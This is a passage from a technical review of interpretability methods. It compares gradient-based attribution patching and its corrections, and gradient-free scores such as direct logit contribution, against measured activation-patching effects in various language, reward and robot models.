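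Freezing can also make the estimate for a single patch more accurate, depending on the patch. Kramár and colleagues analysed a toy model that only rescales a vector to length 1. If a patch turns the vector by 90 degrees without changing its length, the ordinary gradient gives an error as long as the vector, and freezing gives none. If the patch halves the vector without turning it, the ordinary gradient is exact and freezing gives an error of 0.5. Freezing will therefore probably help with patches of an entire residual stream and mostly hurt with patches of single heads or neurons, which change the stream only a little.

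Edin and colleagues' other modification is to halve the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same input, such as a query and a key, are multiplied. In the simplest case, both are proportional to the input X, for example 4X and 5X, and their product is 20X². At X = 3 the product is 180, so setting X to zero changes it by −180. The gradient at X = 3 is 120, and multiplying it by the change in X, −3, gives an estimate of −360, twice the true change.

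Halving the gradient estimate is exact when the replacement is zero, but for a smaller change it can be less accurate than the uncorrected estimate. If X goes from 3 to 2, the product changes by −100, but the gradient estimate is −120 and half of that is −60. Adding the quadratic term gives the exact change in both cases. The second derivative is 40, so the term is ½ × 40 × 9 = 180 when X goes from 3 to 0, which corrects the estimate from −360 to −180. It is ½ × 40 × 1 = 20 when X goes from 3 to 2, which corrects the estimate from −120 to −100.

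### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang propose computing this term for real networks. Storing H would take too much memory for large components, but the correction requires only the product Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product. A first backward pass computes the gradient g and keeps a record of how it was calculated. The dot product g · δ is a single number, and a second backward pass differentiates it with respect to a, which gives Hδ. One more dot product with δ gives δᵀHδ, and half of this goes into the corrected estimate:

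Δ̂ = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For the sigmoid moved from 5 to −5, the correction is −0.328 and the new estimate is −0.394. This is closer to the true change of −0.987 but still less than half of it, because the curvature at 5 reflects little of the steep drop near 0. The correction also partly fixes the estimate for the head in layer 4 of GPT-2 that attribution patching ranked 27th. Its true effect was 0.765, the first-order estimate was 0.174 and the corrected estimate was 0.404, which raised the head to 12th place.

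The same term provides a warning sign. The reliability score divides the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g · δ|)

The main omitted term is small when R is far below 1, but the error may be as large as the estimate when R is near 1. R is 4.9 for the sigmoid and 1.32 for the head in layer 4, high enough to indicate that both estimates may be unreliable. The actual errors were even larger, at 13.8 and 3.4 times the first-order estimates, so R is more useful for identifying unreliable estimates than for measuring their errors. R is undefined when the first-order estimate is exactly zero.

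To guarantee a limit on the remainder, Zhang and Wang assume that H changes by at most C times the distance from a, for some constant C. The remainder is then at most C‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch. The assumption is reasonable for smooth parts of a network, such as softmax and the GeLU and SiLU activation functions, and for layer normalisation as long as its inputs aren't all nearly equal. It fails when a patch crosses the kink in the older ReLU activation function.

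However, the assumption doesn't make the bound informative. For the sigmoid, C can be set to 1/8, the maximum size of its third derivative. The bound for the move from 5 to −5 is then 20.8, but a sigmoid can't change by more than 1. In a real network C is unknown, so Zhang and Wang estimated it from the Hessian at three points along each patch. The resulting bound held for 82% of head-prompt combinations in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. In the other cases the estimate of C was too low, because the bound always holds when C is valid.

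Adding only the second-order correction can make the estimate worse. If the sigmoid's input moves from 1 to −5, its output changes by −0.724, but the first-order estimate is −1.180. The sigmoid curves downwards at 1, so the second-order term lowers the estimate further, to −2.815. Zhang and Wang found this kind of overshoot in Pythia-410M on the IOI task.

To reduce the remainder, they divide the patch into K equal steps and recompute both the gradient and the curvature at the start of each. A step has length ‖δ‖/K, so its remainder is at most C‖δ‖³/(6K³), and the K remainders add up to at most C‖δ‖³/(6K²). Doubling K cuts the bound to a quarter. This derivation needs a slightly stronger assumption than the one they state, because it compares H between points along the path, not only with its value at the start.

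With five steps, starting at 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3, the estimate for the sigmoid is −0.994, within 1% of the true value. However, the estimate need not improve steadily as steps are added. With two steps it is −1.365, because the second step starts at 0, where the slope is steepest, and extends that slope to −5.

### Where the curvature comes from

The AtP* correction for queries and keys deals with one non-linear function next to the component. Zhang and Wang argue that such local repairs miss most of the error, which they trace to the response of the later network. Consider a neuron that applies the activation function f to its input z, and let G be the metric as a function of the neuron's output. The chain rule splits the curvature into two parts:

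d²L/dz² = G′ f″(z) + G″ f′(z)²

The second-order term has two parts, one containing the local curvature f″(z) and the other containing the curvature of the later network, G″. Across three model families, the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between them was 0.04. Using ½f″(z)δ² as the correction gave errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

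The comparison leaves out G′, the gradient of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. G′ differs between neurons and can be positive or negative, so f″ alone could correlate poorly with the full curvature even if the later network were perfectly linear. The correlation of 0.04 rules out f″ alone as a predictor, but it is little evidence for or against a local correction that keeps the gradient, such as the one in AtP*.

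Zhang and Wang also report a contrary result. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35% for neurons patched before the activation function and 4% for neurons patched after it. The later network is the same in both cases, so most of the error for neurons seems to come from the activation function. For the output of an attention head, the error can only come from the later network, because all the head's own non-linear steps come before the patch.

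### Gradients along the path

Another way to deal with changing gradients is to average them. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the measured effect is exactly the average gradient along the straight line from a to a′, multiplied by δ:

Δ = δ · ∫₀¹ ∇L(a + tδ) dt

Integrated gradients approximates this integral by computing the gradient at several points on the line. It doesn't need second derivatives, and its accuracy depends on how well the points cover the places where the gradient changes.

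The version that needs the least computation uses a single gradient, taken halfway along the path. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses this midpoint gradient to analyse patches of parts of a model's internal state. The midpoint gradient removes the quadratic error because it is too steep for one half of the path and equally too shallow for the other. For the product 20X², it gives the exact changes of −180 for the move to zero and −100 for the move to 2. When the third derivative is roughly constant, the remaining error is a quarter of that left by the one-step Hessian correction.

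The table compares the methods on the sigmoid. The average uses gradients at the middle of five equal segments.

| Estimate | From 5 to 4 | From 5 to −5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True change | −0.0113 | −0.987 |
| Gradient at the start | −0.0066 | −0.066 |
| Second-order, one step | −0.0099 | −0.394 |
| Second-order, five steps | −0.0112 | −0.994 |
| Midpoint gradient | −0.0109 | −2.500 |
| Average of five gradients | −0.0113 | −0.991 |

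The midpoint works well for the short move but fails badly for the long one, where it falls on the steepest part of the curve and misses both flat ends. Averaging five gradients is more accurate than taking five second-order steps and needs about half the computation. A result from one function doesn't establish which method is better in general. In networks, Zhang and Wang found no significant difference at equal compute on seven of nine combinations of model and task.

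All the estimates in the table change one component while everything before and beside it stays fixed. Path methods applied this way take too much compute for screening. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten gradients per head take 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Patching every head directly takes only 1,024 forward passes and gives the exact answer. Computing a Hessian-vector product for each component also takes too much compute, because even one extra backward pass per component takes more than the forward pass that would measure the component's effect.

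Moving all components along the path together makes the amount of computation independent of the number of components, but it changes what the score estimates. Suppose the metric is the product of two activations, a₁a₂, and patching changes each from 1 to 0. Patching either one alone changes the metric by −1, which the ordinary gradient predicts exactly. If both activations move together, the average gradient for each is one half, so each gets a score of −0.5. The scores add up to −1, the correct effect of patching both, but each is only half the effect of patching that activation alone.

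Zhang and Wang raise this objection to integrated gradients computed for all components at once, but it also applies to the fast version of their own method. That version computes the corrections for all components from one Hessian-vector product. For component i, this gives δᵢᵀ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ, which includes the interactions with every other component, whereas their error formula for a single patch contains only δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ. In the example of the product, the Hessian has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, so the correct adjustment to each estimate is zero. The batched calculation instead adds 0.5, which changes an exact score of −1 to −0.5.

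## Gradient scores checked against exhaustive intervention

Because exhaustive measurement takes so many runs, researchers have checked gradient scores only on fairly small models, on a few prompts, or in some of a model's layers. Kramár and colleagues tested how well the scores rank components. Zhang and Wang also tested how well the scores estimate the size of each component's effect.

### Rankings in the Pythia models

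Kramár and colleagues describe their 2024 work as the first systematic study of attribution patching. They used Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and treated each component at each token position separately. The components were each attention head's query, key, value and output, and individual MLP neurons. The metric was the negative log probability of the correct next token.

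Many of the experiments used a single pair of prompts. One pair asked for the country of a city, with Barcelona in the original prompt and Beijing in the contrasting one. Another used an IOI sentence, and a third combined two unrelated snippets of ordinary text. The study also used two larger sets, one of 120 IOI pairs built from six names and one in which the next word was "a" or "an".

Attribution patching found the most important components in fewer runs than any alternative, such as patching components in random order, in fixed blocks or in random subsets. It did only somewhat worse on the unrelated snippets, which is tentative evidence that it doesn't need a carefully matched contrast.

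The important components that attribution patching missed were often queries and keys. On the country prompts in Pythia-12B, many of these ranked high by measured effect but far lower by score. In many of these cases the patch changed the attention weights a lot, as expected if saturation caused the error. AtP* corrects for this by recomputing the softmax for queries and keys, which removed most of these false negatives. Because GradDrop helps less over many prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP* method only for single pairs. For sets of prompts, they recommend the softmax correction alone for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons.

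Even with both corrections, a small minority of the important components were false negatives. The study compared only ranks, so it can't show how close the estimates were to the measured effects. It also didn't count false positives, and it left whole layers untested.

### Errors on the most important heads

Zhang and Wang compared the estimated and measured effects of attention heads in 14 combinations of model and task. The models ranged from GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, to Gemma-2-9B. The tasks were IOI, fact completion and "Greater-Than", where the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. Each combination used between 35 and 280 prompts, and the metric was the log probability of the correct token.

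The table shows the top-5 relative error, again relative to the range of measured effects, and how many of the five heads with the largest effects were also among the five with the highest scores. This overlap is available for only nine combinations and appears to be an average over single prompts.

| Task | Models | Top-5 relative error | Top-5 overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 5 | 14.8–22.3% | 78–88% |
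| Greater-Than | 4 | 7.4–44.1% | 70–74% |
| Factual recall | 5 | 41.6–68.7% | 31–47% |

The highest error, 68.7%, is for Pythia-410M on factual recall. Giving every head a score of zero would produce an error of at most 100%, and usually much less, because the five largest effects average less than the full range. The estimates for this case may therefore be no better than scoring every head zero.

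The differences between the rows may come from how the contrasting prompts were made rather than from the tasks. Those for IOI swapped a name, while those for the other two tasks replaced the token at a fixed position with a random one. A random token can disturb the network in ways that have little to do with the task.

With absolute scores averaged over prompts, Kendall's rank correlation ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on IOI to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall, which means the scores put 68% and 86% of head pairs in the right order, respectively. Yet the top-5 error was lower for Pythia-410M (22.3%) than for Gemma-2-2B (51.7%). A low Kendall correlation can come from disorder among the many heads that barely affect the task, which doesn't matter for screening.

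Averaging over prompts helped to find the top heads. The recovery values that Zhang and Wang report for seven combinations work out to 32 of the 35 top-five heads. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was only 47% for single prompts, but the averaged score found all five heads.

A score that ranks heads well overall can still miss an important one. On 50 IOI prompts, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by score. The table shows how many of the top heads the score found at different cut-offs in that experiment, with and without the one-step second-order correction.

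| Heads selected | Attribution patching | With correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 80% | 90% |
| 15 | 93% | 100% |
| 20 | 95% | 100% |
| 26 | 96% | 100% |

At the last three cut-offs, the uncorrected score missed only one head. It ranked 27th, just outside the top 26, the number of heads in Wang and colleagues' account of the task. Zhang and Wang report that attribution patching tends to underestimate heads with large activations, because the name swap changes their output a lot.

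But the recovery measure for GPT-2 small on IOI implies that the score found all of the top ten heads, including this one. The two results can't both hold for the same prompts and averaging method, so the miss may depend on the choice of prompts or on whether one averages absolute scores.

### Component type and size of disturbance

Attribution patching is much more accurate for the typical component than the top-5 errors suggest. The next table gives median relative errors over all component-prompt pairs, mostly from factual prompts with a random token as the contrast.

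| Component | Models | Median error | After one-step correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention head output | 4 | 4.1–7.4% | 0.5–1.3% |
| Neuron, after activation function | 2 | 4.3–6.2% | 4.0–6.1% |
| Neuron, before activation function | 3 | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| Residual stream | 2 | 42–45% | 14% |
| Output of a whole MLP layer | 1 | 46% | 16% |

These results fit Nanda's experience that the approximation works for head outputs and fails for the whole residual stream. Agreement was closest for sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in the residual stream that are found by a separately trained network and meant to be meaningful. Across about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 small, the Pearson correlation between estimated and measured effects on IOI was at least 0.9996. Each feature is a small part of the stream, so patching one usually disturbs the network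 very little.

The error also depends on the replacement value, though neither zeros nor activations from another prompt are consistently easier to predict. Using activations from another prompt instead of zeros raised the median error for head outputs from 9% to 13% for Pythia-410M on IOI, but lowered it from 13% to 5% for GPT-2 small on IOI and from 19% to 17% for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall. In Pythia-1B, the error was 43% with random tokens and 13% with activations from another prompt. Zhang and Wang treat the 43% as an outlier because it comes from only 320 head–prompt combinations with unusually large disturbances.

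The choice of metric made less difference. For 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, patched before the activation function, the error was 33% with the raw logit, 39% with the logit difference and 41% with the log probability.

Attribution patching can succeed in one model and fail in another, even for the same kind of component. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instruction, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, swapping "left" and "right" or deleting the text. They then restored the original attention output of one layer at a time in the part of the model that generates the movements. They measured the effect on the model's loss, which is the squared error in its prediction for a demonstrated movement. They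 computed gradient scores on 10,000 time steps of recorded robot tasks and directly patched a subset of the layers.

| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5 without changed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

Attribution patching predicted both the sizes and the order of the effects well for GR00T N1.7, but it was practically useless for π0.5. The worst errors came from changed directions in four layers, where the scores were between 0.0002 and 0.0013 but the measured effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35. These scores had the wrong sign and were at least 38 times too small in magnitude.

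Leaving out the changed directions raised the rank correlation only to 0.251, which was not statistically significant, so they can't be the whole explanation. Component size can't explain the difference between the models either, because patching covered whole attention layers in both. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that errors build up when more non-linear layers lie between the patch and the output. However, they say in one place that errors are largest in early layers and in another that errors grow in later layers. Their data show that agreement in one model doesn't guarantee agreement in another, but not what causes the difference.

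In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) provide weaker evidence that gradient scores can work for whole layers. They looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B behind its choices between earlier and later rewards. Direct patching on 71 prompt pairs gave the largest effects for the attention output of layer 24 and the MLP outputs of layers 35 and 31. EAP-IG, a gradient score for the connections between components, peaked at layer 24 and again between layers 31 and 35. But the two methods used different prompts, and their agreement about the strongest layers doesn't show whether EAP-IG missed other important ones.

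The evidence for good agreement is therefore strongest for moderate disturbances to small components, such as single head outputs, neurons patched after the activation function and sparse autoencoder features. IOI with swapped names gives the most consistent results for head outputs. For the residual stream and whole layers, attribution patching needs a direct check in each new model.

### What the corrections gain

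With one step, the second-order correction lowered the top-5 error in 13 of the 14 combinations, but by widely varying amounts. On Greater-Than in Gemma-2-2B, the error fell from 7.4% to 0.6%, while on factual recall in Pythia-410M it fell only from 68.7% to 65.6%. The table shows the top-5 error for six of the combinations. The "ten gradients" column gives results for integrated gradients, computed by averaging ten gradients along each head's own path.

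| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps | Ten gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
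| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | — |

On IOI in Pythia-410M, where the patches are very large, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. Dividing the patch into three or more steps prevented the overshoot, but the error was only slightly lower than with no correction.

Zhang and Wang say in their text that one step cuts the top-5 error for attention heads by 72 to 90%. Their main results don't support this. The median reduction over the 14 combinations is about 26%, and only Greater-Than in Gemma-2-2B shows a reduction of more than 62%. The 72 to 90% matches a different measure, the error over all combinations of head and prompt:

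| Model, factual recall | Median error over all heads | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-410M | 4.1% to 1.1% (72% lower) | 68.7% to 65.6% (4% lower) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% to 0.5% (90% lower) | 41.6% to 35.8% (14% lower) |

Most heads have little effect on any given prompt, so the median relative error mainly describes heads that a screen would discard. The correction works very well for those heads but often much less well for the ones the screen is meant to find. The improvement was intermediate in an experiment that swapped landmarks in factual prompts, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. There the correction cut the mean absolute error by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia-410M. The mean absolute error depends more on large effects than the median relative error does.

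More accurate estimates also don't always select heads better. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, five steps raised the top-5 overlap from 70% to 83%. But when scores were averaged over prompts, the published figures for six combinations of model and task imply that plain attribution patching found 29 of the 30 top-five heads and the one-step correction found 26. Two of the correction's three additional misses were on IOI in Pythia-410M, where it overshoots. Kendall's correlation changed by at most 0.015 in all six.

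The remaining errors on factual recall are hard to explain by curvature. In Pythia-410M, three different approximations gave errors on this task within two percentage points of each other, all above 63%. Integrated gradients along a head's own path should also become more accurate with more points, but on IOI in the same model the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. The scores and the measurements may therefore differ in something else, such as numerical precision or exactly what the patch replaces. If so, the high errors on factual recall make the linear approximation look worse than it is.

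Zhang and Wang also compared their correction with two others, AtP* and GIM, on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M. GIM is the modified backward pass from Edin and colleagues described earlier. The table gives median errors.

| Method | Attention heads | Neurons before activation function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution patching | 4.4% | 35.2% |
| AtP* | 2.9% | 33.8% |
| GIM | 2.6% | 31.4% |
| One-step correction | 1.0% | 11.7% |

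This comparison is a weak test of AtP* because it covers only head outputs and neurons. The method's softmax correction applies to queries and keys, where Kramár and colleagues found most of the benefit. Zhang and Wang also wrote their own version of AtP*. They describe GradDrop as suppressing components whose activation moves into a different region, whereas the original removes the gradient through one layer at a time.

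GIM improved the median error, but its error on the top 5 heads was higher than that of plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the top-5 error was 54.7% with GIM and 18.1% with attribution patching. This isn't surprising, since GIM is designed to reveal joint effects rather than the effect of patching one head.

### Accurate scores and faithful circuits

Many researchers use gradient scores to assemble a circuit and judge it by its faithfulness, meaning how well the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour. MIB, a mechanistic interpretability benchmark from 2025, tests the faithfulness of circuits made of connections between components. It keeps the highest-scoring connections, disables the rest, measures task performance and repeats this for circuits of different sizes.

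MIB summarises the results with two metrics. CPR is the area under the curve of recovered performance, and higher is better. For CPR, MIB selects connections by signed score, which favours those that help the model give the right answer. CPR can exceed 1, presumably because a circuit can outperform the whole model when it leaves out connections that work against the right answer. CMD measures how far the circuit's performance is from the model's in either direction, and lower is better. For CMD, MIB selects connections by absolute score, so the circuit also includes those that work against the right answer.

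Zhang and Wang used MIB to compare plain attribution patching, EAP-IG and their own correction in six combinations of model and task. EAP-IG is the version of integrated gradients that moves all components along the path together. Its CPR was higher than that of plain attribution patching in all six combinations, but its CMD was worse in all three that used Gemma-2-2B. The five-step correction beat both on both measures in five of the six. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B:

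| Score | Top-5 error for single heads | CPR | CMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution patching | 16.5% | 1.28 | 0.0445 |
| One-step correction | 9.1% | 1.35 | 0.0509 |
| Five-step correction | 6.6% | 2.15 | 0.0544 |
| EAP-IG | — | 3.29 | 0.0541 |

Here the most accurate score for single heads had the worst CMD, and the least accurate had the best. EAP-IG had clearly the best CPR. A similar but much smaller mismatch occurred on IOI in GPT-2 small, where using five steps instead of one reduced the error for single heads from 12.0% to 3.0% but raised CMD from 0.0245 to 0.0253.

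A method can be better at scoring single components but worse at finding a faithful circuit, or the reverse. Accurate single-component scores must be right for each component while all the others are intact, but a circuit can be faithful even if some scores are wrong, as long as the right connections end up above the cut-off. The MIB comparison doesn't include GIM, so it can't show whether GIM's changes to the gradient make circuits more faithful.

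MIB disables many connections together but gives only a total for each set, so it doesn't show which interactions the scores got wrong. The other comparisons between scores and measured effects patch one component at a time, so they can't test additivity. Zhang and Wang point out that patching several components together adds an error term for every pair, and they leave these terms out because there are too many to compute. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone form 10,296 pairs. Even a perfectly accurate score for single patches would rank backup components low, because they matter mainly when other components are disabled.

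## Scores read from activations, output contributions or weights

Gradient scores estimate how the rest of the network would respond to the loss of a component. Scores that use no gradient each measure only one factor in that response: how active the component is, how much its output adds to the answer, or how strongly later components read that output. They need at most a forward pass, and they avoid the errors that arise when the gradient changes as a component is removed. But the effect of an ablation depends on all these factors together, so a score can measure one of them exactly and still predict the effect badly.

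### Direct contribution and total effect

Direct contribution, the projection of a component's output onto the answer direction, leaves out the component's effect through later components. Suppose an early component writes 2 units in a direction that doesn't affect the logits, and a later component writes 3 units towards the right answer for each unit it reads. The answer gains 6 units, all counted as the later component's direct contribution, although removing either component would lose all 6.

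Direct contribution can also overstate the effect of removing a component. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) identified heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently erase an earlier head's output. If the earlier head adds 5 units to the answer's logit and a later head cancels 80% of whatever the earlier head adds, removing the earlier head lowers the answer's logit by only 1 unit.

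| Component | Direct contribution | Change when removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early component that supplies a later one | 0 | −6 |
| The later component | 6 | −6 |
| Early head with an eraser after it | 5 | −1 |
| The eraser | −4 | +4 |

Components near the output influence fewer later components, so their direct contribution is usually closer to their total effect, but the two can still differ. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, found late heads in a Gemma model with a direct contribution of zero. Ablating them still changed the model's preference between the signs, because later MLP layers used their output. Self-repair, such as the Hydra effect, can further increase the difference between direct contribution and total effect.

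### A comparison in reward models

Developers train chat models using reward models, which take a prompt and an answer and output one number for the answer's quality. Direct contribution is especially easy to compute for a reward model because the output is a single projection of the final residual stream. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared direct contribution with activation patching for the 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers in each of two reward models. Patching replaced a component's activations on the preferred answer with its activations on the rejected one.

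The table gives the Spearman correlation between the absolute direct contribution and the absolute patching effect across the 64 components.

| Type of preference | Skywork | ArmoRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork, components with large direct contributions tended to have smaller patching effects. For helpfulness, the MLPs in layers 31, 30 and 29 had the largest direct contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 reward units. The largest patching effects came from the MLPs in layers 0 and 1, at 30.31 and 11.53, and the attention in layer 0, at 6.09. On ArmoRM, the two measures were almost unrelated on average. For correctness, the Pearson correlation was 0.42 but the rank correlation was only 0.125, a difference Nadaf attributes to single extreme components.

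Each correlation comes from one pair of answers. Patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for computing direct contributions. The evidence that late MLPs rank high in direct contribution is stronger, since the last MLP was among the top ten components in at least 192 of 200 pairs for every model and preference type. It is not known whether the patching ranking is as stable.

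Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, arguing that other paths can replace a late MLP but not an early layer. Redundancy can't explain a small effect for the MLP in layer 31, because no later layer can compensate for it. Apart from the final normalisation, patching this MLP at the last token should change the reward by exactly the difference between its direct contributions on the two answers.

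The way the patches line up may explain more. Nadaf measured direct contribution only at the last token, but patched every position up to the length of the shorter text. If the rejected answer is shorter than the preferred one, the patch never reaches the preferred answer's last token, so patching the last MLP has no effect. If the rejected answer is longer, that last token receives an activation from partway through the rejected answer.

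Mismatched positions may also inflate the effects of early layers. The effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average reward gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected answers for helpfulness. Patching in activations from unrelated words can scramble the text for all later layers, which is the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. Another mismatch is that ArmoRM combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt, while the direct contributions use a plain average of the 19 directions.

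Early components could still rank low by direct contribution and high by patching because, as in the first example, every later layer depends on them. But the correlation of −0.256 also reflects differences in token position and text, so it's a poor estimate of how well direct contribution predicts the effect of a well-matched patch.

### Choosing heads by what they write

Direct contribution works better for finding a group of heads that a task needs. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used it on questions about a fact hidden in a long text, where the answer need not repeat any word of the fact. For each position j that a head reads, the contribution to the answer's logit is

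φⱼ = αⱼ u · (W vⱼ)

αⱼ is the attention weight on the position, vⱼ is the value vector there, W is the head's output matrix and u is the unembedding vector of the answer. The score is the sum of φⱼ over the positions in the fact, minus the contribution of an average passage of the same length. The subtraction removes heads that promote the answer regardless of the text.

To test the score, Gema and colleagues replaced the query vectors of the top-scoring heads with their averages and used ROUGE-L to measure the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads reduced ROUGE-L from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads identified by the strongest earlier method, which selects heads that copy the word they attend to, reduced it to 0.292. Disabling random heads made little difference.

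Another version of the score uses only the attention weights αⱼ and ignores what the head writes. The table shows ROUGE-L after disabling the heads selected using each version, so a lower value means a better selection.

| Model | Heads disabled | Full score | Attention only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

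Including the output helped in three of the six models and made little difference in two. In Gemma-3-27B, attention alone was better.

Removing heads that write towards the answer might lower its logit whether or not they retrieve anything, so Gema and colleagues disabled heads that contributed strongly to the answer from other parts of the text. Performance stayed near its original level, so a large direct contribution wasn't enough to make these heads necessary.

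The score was much worse at finding heads that matter individually. Only 2 of its top 10 heads in Qwen3-8B, and 3 of 10 in Gemma-3-12B, were also among the top 10 by activation patching. Gema and colleagues therefore treat the listed heads as jointly necessary. Disabling the whole group destroys the behaviour, but using the score to screen single heads would miss most of those with the largest effects.

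Removing heads chosen by direct contribution can also have the opposite of the expected effect. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) ablated the six heads that, judged by projection alone, contributed most to a classifier's correct negative decisions. The classifier lost 273 correct positives and gained 47 correct negatives. When a separate measure of each head's contribution was also used to choose the heads, the classifier lost 138 correct positives and 9 correct negatives.

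### How strongly later components read an output

*Every Component Is a Lookup* scores what direct contribution omits, the influence of a component's output on later components. An attention head compares its query with a key at each position, and an earlier component's output changes each comparison by some amount. Adding the same amount everywhere leaves the softmax unchanged, so the score is the standard deviation of these amounts across positions. Changes of 3, 3 and 3 give a score of 0, while changes of 6, 3 and 0 give about 2.4. For a later MLP, the score is the length of the vector that results from multiplying the component's output by the MLP's input weights:

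attention score = stdₛ⟨x_q, cₛ⟩
MLP score = ‖c W_up‖

Here c is the component's output, x_q is the residual stream at the query's position, and the brackets stand for the head's comparison of query and key. Each component has two scores, one summed over all later attention heads and the other over all later MLPs. The scores came from 1,000 sentences of ordinary text and involve no particular task or answer.

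To test the scores, the study subtracted a component's output from the input of either all later attention layers or all later MLP layers. It then measured the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on 200 other sentences. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the scores and these rises for five Pythia models.

| Model | Knockouts | Attention, within layers | MLP, within layers | Attention, all layers | MLP, all layers |
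| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160M | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 410M | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 1.4B | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 2.8B | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 6.9B | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The within-layer figures are the stricter test because components in the same layer can influence the same later components. An earlier component can influence more later components, which tends to raise both its score and the damage from knocking it out. The wide spacing of the tested components' scores, noted earlier, improves both kinds of figure.

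These knockouts cut only one of the routes by which a component affects the model's output. When a component's output is removed from the attention layers' inputs, the MLPs still receive it and it still contributes directly to the logits. An ordinary ablation removes all three routes. The high correlations therefore show that a score for one route predicts the damage from cutting that route, but leave open whether either score predicts the total effect. The last MLP, for example, has zero for both scores however much it adds to the answer, because no later layer takes its output as input.

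This test also used a different score and intervention from the one on reward models, so the correlations of 0.86 and 0.90 don't contradict Nadaf's −0.256. Nadaf tested the direct route against a patch of the whole component.

The same study also tried passing the credit for each component's direct contribution back to the earlier components that produced it. On IOI, this gave components in layer 0 a lot of credit whether or not the prompt contained a repeated name. The table shows two heads' share of the credit for the heads that steer GPT-2 small's name movers away from "John", on IOI prompts and on matched prompts with three different names.

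| Head | Repeated name | Three different names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 3, head 0 | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| Layer 0, head 11 | 13.86% | 14.40% |

The layer 3 head helps detect the repetition, and it loses nearly all of its score on prompts without any. A ranking from IOI prompts alone would put the layer 0 head well above it. Whether that ranking is wrong depends on whether the ablation removes what the layer 0 head supplies on every prompt. Zeroing removes it, but patching from the matched prompt doesn't.

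### Activation size and class selectivity

Activation size is flawed as a predictor because it can change without changing what the network does. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times as large but leaves the network's output the same on every input. Zeroing the neuron also has the same effect as before. Pruning rules based on activation size therefore work only to the extent that training keeps the activation scales of different neurons comparable.

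Class selectivity avoids this problem because it is a ratio. It measures how much more a unit responds to one class of image than to the others:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's mean activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on bedrooms and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Researchers had long studied highly selective units on the assumption that they were important, and Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablating units one at a time.

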